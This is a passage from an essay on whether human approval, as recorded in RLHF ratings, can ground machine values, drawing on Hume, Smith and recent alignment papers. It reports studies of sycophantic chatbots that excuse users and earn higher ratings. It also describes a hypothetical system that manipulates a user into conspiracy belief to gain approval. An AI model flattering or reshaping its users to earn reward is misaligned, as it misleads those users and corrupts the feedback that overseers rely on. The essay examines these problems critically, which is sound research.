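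The biological side is equally tentative. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the preprint behind the hypothesis, is about how genes could make people react to insults when they have to learn what an insult is. It combines findings about the amygdala, the brainstem and other areas into an account described in its subtitle as a sketch. Nobody has yet identified the groups of cells that Byrnes thinks produce the reward.

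The hypothesis is also hard to test against people who defy everyone around them. Byrnes suggests that they may be seeking the approval of a historical figure or a film character. That may often be true, but almost everyone admires somebody, so it is unclear what kind of rebel would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Approval Reward may not explain Smith's distinction either. A plagiarist can imagine readers who admire his book because they think he wrote it, or readers who know he copied it, and only the second group would make him ashamed. Byrnes accepts that the same reward leads people to hide their mistakes and tell others what they want to hear, so he needs something else to explain why honest people imagine an audience that knows the truth.

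One reader objected that the hypothesis doesn't explain why people enforce norms. If a woman's friends value honesty, she can win their approval by being honest. But punishing a liar will win their approval only if they already see punishment as a sign that she values honesty. Somebody must have punished liars before anyone could learn to see it that way. Approval Reward could therefore keep people punishing liars, but it could not have started them doing so.

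Byrnes answered that anger starts it. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, each may get angry with the other for standing in her way. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. A girl who admires someone in baggy jeans can then sneer at a classmate in tight ones to show whose side she is on. This explains why people enforce rules about clothes even when breaking them harms no one, which sympathy with victims could not explain. But Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how a disagreement makes one sister see the other as an enemy, and his answer means that Approval Reward needs help from another motive.

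### Advice from a machine that takes your side

If approval shapes how people judge their own conduct, a chatbot that takes its user's side in a quarrel should affect how the user judges their own part in it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, and the journal version (2026) added a third.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined they had written a post on an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had excused them. Each participant read one post and then a reply that either excused the writer or agreed with the forum.

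In the remaining experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the reply took the participant's side.

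| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to these ratings. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. Even so, half a point is a substantial change after one short conversation. The researchers deliberately asked about quarrels in which it was unclear who was at fault, and Smith would have expected other people's opinions to matter most in such cases.

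However, the other chatbot told people that they were in the wrong, and there was no comparison group that received balanced advice or went without advice. The experiments therefore show that approval and disapproval have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism, which may have made people readier to apologise. The researchers also measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

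In both of the original experiments, participants rated the approving replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones, and their own likelihood of using the AI again about 13 per cent higher. They described the approving and critical AIs as objective about equally often. So if J.'s neighbour was unsure about his conduct until a chatbot reassured him, a thumbs-up from him that is used for training partly records an opinion the chatbot gave him.

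### Approval before and after

Should we count the neighbour's opinion from before the conversation or from after it? Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this question in mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of a learning machine has a set of situations, a set of actions and one fixed reward function that scores each action. In their model, the person's reward function can change, and the machine's actions can change it, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

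In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob does not want to see them, and he scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores seeing more at +100. Suppose that he always scores being left alone at 0, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories three days in a row.

| Whose judgement counts | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
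|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob before he saw any | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that tries to please Bob as he is each day will turn him into a believer, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to get clicks over a long period have this kind of aim. They compare RLHF with the last row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

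Counting only Bob's first opinion protects him here. But if the system had met him when he was already a believer, it would keep him one, and if he later changed his mind on his own, it would try to change it back. A system that looked only one day ahead, much as MONA gives each step credit only for its own reward, would also protect Bob if the first day were judged by the values he holds that day, since that day brings a loss of 100. But it could still show him misleading headlines, which people click on at once and resent later. A system that looked further ahead would learn to avoid those, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

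Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules. One counts the opinions Bob would have had without the machine, but this gives a good teacher no credit for changing a student's mind. Another allows an action only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no machine. This is safe, but the two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the machine may do nothing. The researchers concluded that each rule either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. They still hope for acceptable compromises, since people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

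They also describe a case where the scores are the same but the change seems harmless. Suppose a girl hates her first piano lesson and would score it at −100, but the lessons gradually teach her to love music, and she then scores them at +100. Many people would say that her later opinion should count, though they would say the opposite about Bob. Since the scores are identical, they must have some other reason, such as whether the new opinion is based on anything true or whether what she has come to love is worth loving.

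## Can approval ground an account of what human values are?

Bob and the girl who learned to love the piano end up with identical scores, so a developer who wants to count her later opinion but not his needs another standard. Hume offered one in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. He defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator the feeling of approbation, and treated the rest as "a plain matter of fact". We find out which actions people approve of, look for what those actions have in common, and draw general conclusions. Developers who fit a reward model to ratings do something similar, but a computer searches for the common features.

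Hume's method suggests an argument that machines can learn human values from approval:

1. Values are what suitably placed spectators would approve of.
2. Recorded approvals come from approval of that kind.
3. The people who give them are suitably placed, or developers can correct their errors.
4. Therefore machines can learn values from the record.

A record of approvals covers only a small part of what people might approve of, but anyone who finds the general principles behind those approvals can predict what people will approve of in new cases. In the *Treatise*, Hume observed that people's duties are almost infinite in number, so nobody could be born with a separate instinct for each. A few general principles must therefore produce all their moral feelings.

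De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that the same may be true of everything else people value. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would endanger the cousin's health. In his formula, an outcome's worth to someone is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values.

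His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose, using invented figures, that she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Vaccination is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6 to her, even if she sees no value in it for its own sake. A machine that has learned why she wants it can predict that she would also rather not share an office with someone who has flu, which it could not do from a record of her approval of vaccination alone.

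### Would cruelty be good if people approved of it?

Reid's objection that a change in human nature could turn vice into virtue also applies to the claim that values are what suitably placed spectators would approve of. If a drug made everyone approve of cruelty, cruelty would apparently become good. Hume thought that only disease or madness could destroy people's moral feelings. But he also held that the standard of taste comes from the constitution of those who judge, and ultimately from the God who gave it to them. Creatures with a different constitution would then have had a different standard, so the objection applies even if human moral feelings are as durable as Hume thought.

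A sentimentalist can reply, as the defender of ideal observers can, by fixing the standard to people's present feelings. We then judge the drugged world by our own feelings, as we would measure a table there with our own ruler even if everyone else used a longer one. By this standard, cruelty is still bad in a world where everyone approves of it.

This is the right verdict, but people in the drugged world could also fix the standard to their own feelings and conclude that our kindness is bad. The sentimentalist can say that they would mean something else by "bad", but he has not shown that our feelings deserve to be the standard. A slave-owning society could likewise have fixed the standard to its approval of slavery. He has a better answer in this case, because the slave owners would probably have stopped approving of slavery if they had sympathised with everyone involved.

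The reply also matters for training machines, because if present feelings set the standard, later approvals are evidence of value only if people's feelings have not changed. A chatbot that made its users more callous might earn more approval for callous advice, but the advice would be no better.

Hume discussed a real change of this kind in Nero, who had his mother killed and soon stopped feeling any horror at the crime. Hume blamed flattery and a long career of wrongdoing, and wrote that other people detest Nero because of "the rectitude of our disposition". If "rectitude" means that their feelings are morally correct, Hume's definition of virtue is circular. He might just mean that flattery has not hardened them. But parents and teachers change people's feelings too, so he would need a reason to count education as an improvement and flattery as damage.

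People also value many things that have little to do with moral approval. De Font-Reaulx's examples include burgers, national holidays, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. A spectator with no interest in football has no reason to prefer a goal for Liverpool to one for their opponents, though a fan cares a great deal which team scores. A machine that helps people has to learn that they value such things, and it can do so without consulting any spectator. The claim that values are what spectators would approve of is therefore plausible only for moral values.

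### What kind of approval does a click record?

Hume remarked that wine and music please people in different ways. This is a problem for the claim that recorded approvals are of the right kind, because a thumbs-up is the same click whether the user feels amusement, relief or moral admiration. The user may not be able to tell these feelings apart. Hume also noticed that people find it hard to hear an enemy's voice as musical, though someone with a fine ear and self-command can. A rater may likewise mark down a sound answer because it supports a party he dislikes.

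Paid raters usually answer a narrower question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters judge how good an answer is of its kind, for example how well it follows the user's instructions. Someone can honestly call a begging letter excellent of its kind without approving of the person who sends it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also imagine users who say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. The same people might oppose such a model once they considered the authors' rights.

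Some ratings may not record any attitude at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. They examined two collections of ratings used for RLHF. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Answers that change for no reason are poor evidence of what someone values, though consistency does not make a rater right, since a bigot can be consistent too.

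Developers can solve part of this problem by asking people directly for moral verdicts, as the Delphi project did, and by repeating the question later. They would then have to give up most of their data, or at least stop treating it as a record of moral approval, because most of it records people's answers to other questions.

### Are raters suitable spectators?

Someone may give a sincere moral verdict but be badly placed to judge. The table compares Hume's conditions with common ways of collecting ratings.

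| What Hume required of a spectator | How developers often collect ratings | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| He knows all the relevant circumstances, and waits if he does not | Raters have a few minutes and must choose | Give raters more time and sources, and accept "I can't tell" |
| He has no personal interest in the matter | Users rate advice about their own lives | Ask people who are not involved |
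| He takes a general view that others can share | Raters say which answer they prefer | Ask how the answer would affect everyone concerned |
| He judges a lasting character, of which an action is only a sign | Raters compare single answers | Show raters how the model treats many different people |

The condition about character is easy to overlook. Suppose J.'s neighbour tells a chatbot his side of the story, and it assures him that he did nothing wrong. J. then tells it his own side, and it assures J. that the neighbour exploited him. A rater who reads only one of these conversations may find the reply kind, but one who reads both will realise that the chatbot sides with whoever is talking to it. A chatbot may not have a character in Hume's sense, but it has regular tendencies, and training changes them.

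Developers can check some of these conditions without settling any moral question, much as the key in the barrel tested the two wine tasters. But they have to set up such checks deliberately. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses machines that learn moral reasons from a human "moral judge", and notes that RLHF does not by itself ensure that the feedback comes from such a person.

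Two raters who pass every check for ignorance and self-interest may still disagree about how much selfishness to excuse, and nobody can call either of them wrong without first taking a view about selfishness. Developers can therefore correct raters' ignorance and self-interest, but not everything a critic might consider a moral mistake.

### What would the record be evidence of?

Suppose a hundred people read J.'s story and ninety record that the neighbour acted wrongly. How we should interpret their answers depends on what a moral judgement is.

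Suppose ninety people out of a hundred say an act is wrong and ten say it is not. If moral judgements report the speaker's own feelings, these answers are excellent evidence that ninety people disapprove, and the other ten are not mistaken. A machine that can predict each person's answer has learned everything there is to learn, but its predictions give it no reason to act on one group's feelings over the other's. If the judgements are about what an ideal observer would feel, the answers are less direct evidence, but they are useful if we know roughly how far ordinary people differ from the ideal observer, and in which direction.

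On the expressivist view, the record shows which attitudes people have, but there is no further fact about the neighbour for those attitudes to measure. A developer who trains a machine to act on the majority's attitude is therefore taking the majority's side, not just collecting data. She may be right to do so, but if she says she is right, she is expressing an attitude of her own.

If moral judgements are claims that conduct merits blame, the ninety people's judgements are evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the people are. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time when each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. Collecting more approvals therefore makes the majority more reliable if individuals are usually right and less reliable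 if they are usually wrong, and counting the approvals can't show which is the case.

### From what people approve to what is right

A rationalist can object that even a perfect record would show only what people approve of, not what anyone ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, develop this objection by distinguishing two ways to give a machine values. Mimetic alignment imitates people's behaviour, preferences or survey answers, so it would make a machine as honest as the average person. Anchored alignment ties the machine's conduct to a moral concept, such as honesty or fairness, so the machine would be honest even where most people are not.

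Kim and colleagues rely on the rule that Hare called Hume's Law, by which it does not follow from "Few people tell the truth" that lying is ethical. They give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. They contrast it with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians did, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people.

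Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to have our values, though they accept that it would fill the gap and make the argument valid. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People do not even want all the values they see in others.

These objections count against learning values by copying behaviour, but a sentimentalist proposes to learn them from approval. People who cheat a little usually disapprove of cheating, at least in others. And if people do not want the values they see around them, a record of their approval and disapproval will include that.

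Kim and colleagues have a stronger example in the Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. The vote was a considered verdict rather than a bad habit. A sentimentalist can answer that the delegates were not suitable spectators, because they were deciding on their own privileges and leaving out the people who would suffer. He can also say that he does not derive an "ought" from facts alone, because he starts from the claim that values are what suitable spectators would approve of, which connects facts about approval to the "ought".

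The rationalist will then ask why anyone should accept the claim, since people who understand Hume's definition can still wonder whether something is really right even if every suitable spectator approves of it. The sentimentalist may reply that these people are wondering whether they would still approve of it if they thought about it longer. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks approval must be judged by some other standard.

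Those who prefer anchored alignment have to say what the anchor is. One anchor Kim and colleagues propose is a rule much like the Kantian test of consistency. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would install better security and he could not get away with it, so the theft breaks the rule. This seems a strange explanation of why theft is wrong, since it leaves out the shopkeeper's loss. Blackburn's blameless man, who pays his credit card bill in full each month, also appears to break the rule.

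Kim and colleagues recognise that applying such a rule requires facts about what people accept. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. The rule permits it there, but might not where nobody expects it. Kim and colleagues call this combination of principle and observation hybrid alignment. It treats popular approval as a fact about the situation, not as the standard of right and wrong. Hume's theory also combines principle and observation, because it counts only the approvals of a spectator who meets certain conditions. The dispute is over whether those conditions get their authority from reason or from what people care about.

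### Other places to look for human values

Economists and many AI researchers start from choices and preferences. Choices are easy to observe but hard to interpret. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf, he may like anchovies, or he may have mistaken them for tuna. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even an accurate list of preferences would show only that someone prefers one thing to another, not why. Such a list also can't represent choices where people can't rank the options. Someone choosing between a democracy where he risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not think them equally good.

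People also have preferences about their preferences, as Lewis's smoker does, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that it is unclear which of these a machine should follow. It could follow what a person would prefer if he were fully informed, which would help with de Font-Reaulx's example of someone who smokes only because he thinks it harmless. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reply that preferences themselves do not determine what counts as full information or which choices to disregard. Anyone who makes these corrections brings in a moral standard from outside. Hume's suitable spectator has the same difficulty, so this is no reason to prefer approval to preferences. Approval has an advantage where other people are affected, because a man's preferences about his own money do not settle whether he owes some of it to J.

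Another proposal defines human values as the likes, dislikes and moral intuitions that natural selection gave people. This would make human values a subject for science, and it explains why almost everyone hates pain. But natural selection also gave people a taste for sugar that now makes many of them ill, and a tendency to favour their own group. We need a further standard to decide which of these drives a machine should serve. Hume warned against identifying virtue with what is natural, writing that if "natural" means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as the most brutal barbarity.

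In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that machines should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This resembles Firth's ideal observer, but it starts from what people want rather than how they react as spectators. It handles the examples of the smoker and the taste for sugar well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put either idea into practice. People's wishes might also still conflict after so much reflection, which would leave developers with the disagreements they started with.

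Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models of value, which include the reasons behind people's preferences and the connections between their values. They think written principles are too vague for this. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. It doesn't ask which reply they prefer, because people would divide along familiar lines, or what their values are, because many might answer with slogans.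 Klingefjord and colleagues count such a criterion as a value if people use it to make choices and not merely as a means to something else.

People who disagree about abortion may agree that the reply should be kind but still disagree about what a kind reply would say. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. To tell a real improvement in someone's values from drift, they suggest asking whether the new value corrects a mistake or omission in the old one. For example, a woman torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for her listener, which explains when each matters more. This is a sensible test, but somebody has to judge that respect is the better value, and the natural person to ask is the woman herself.

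Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the more modest aim of building machines that meet the standards of their particular roles. A good assistant respects the user's values, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and may refuse to help the user harm someone else. When J.'s neighbour asks for advice, such an assistant would help him while also taking J. into account. They think everyone concerned should negotiate and agree on these standards, and they treat recorded preferences only as information about what people care about. Approval could likewise be evidence of what makes an assistant good without itself making the assistant good.
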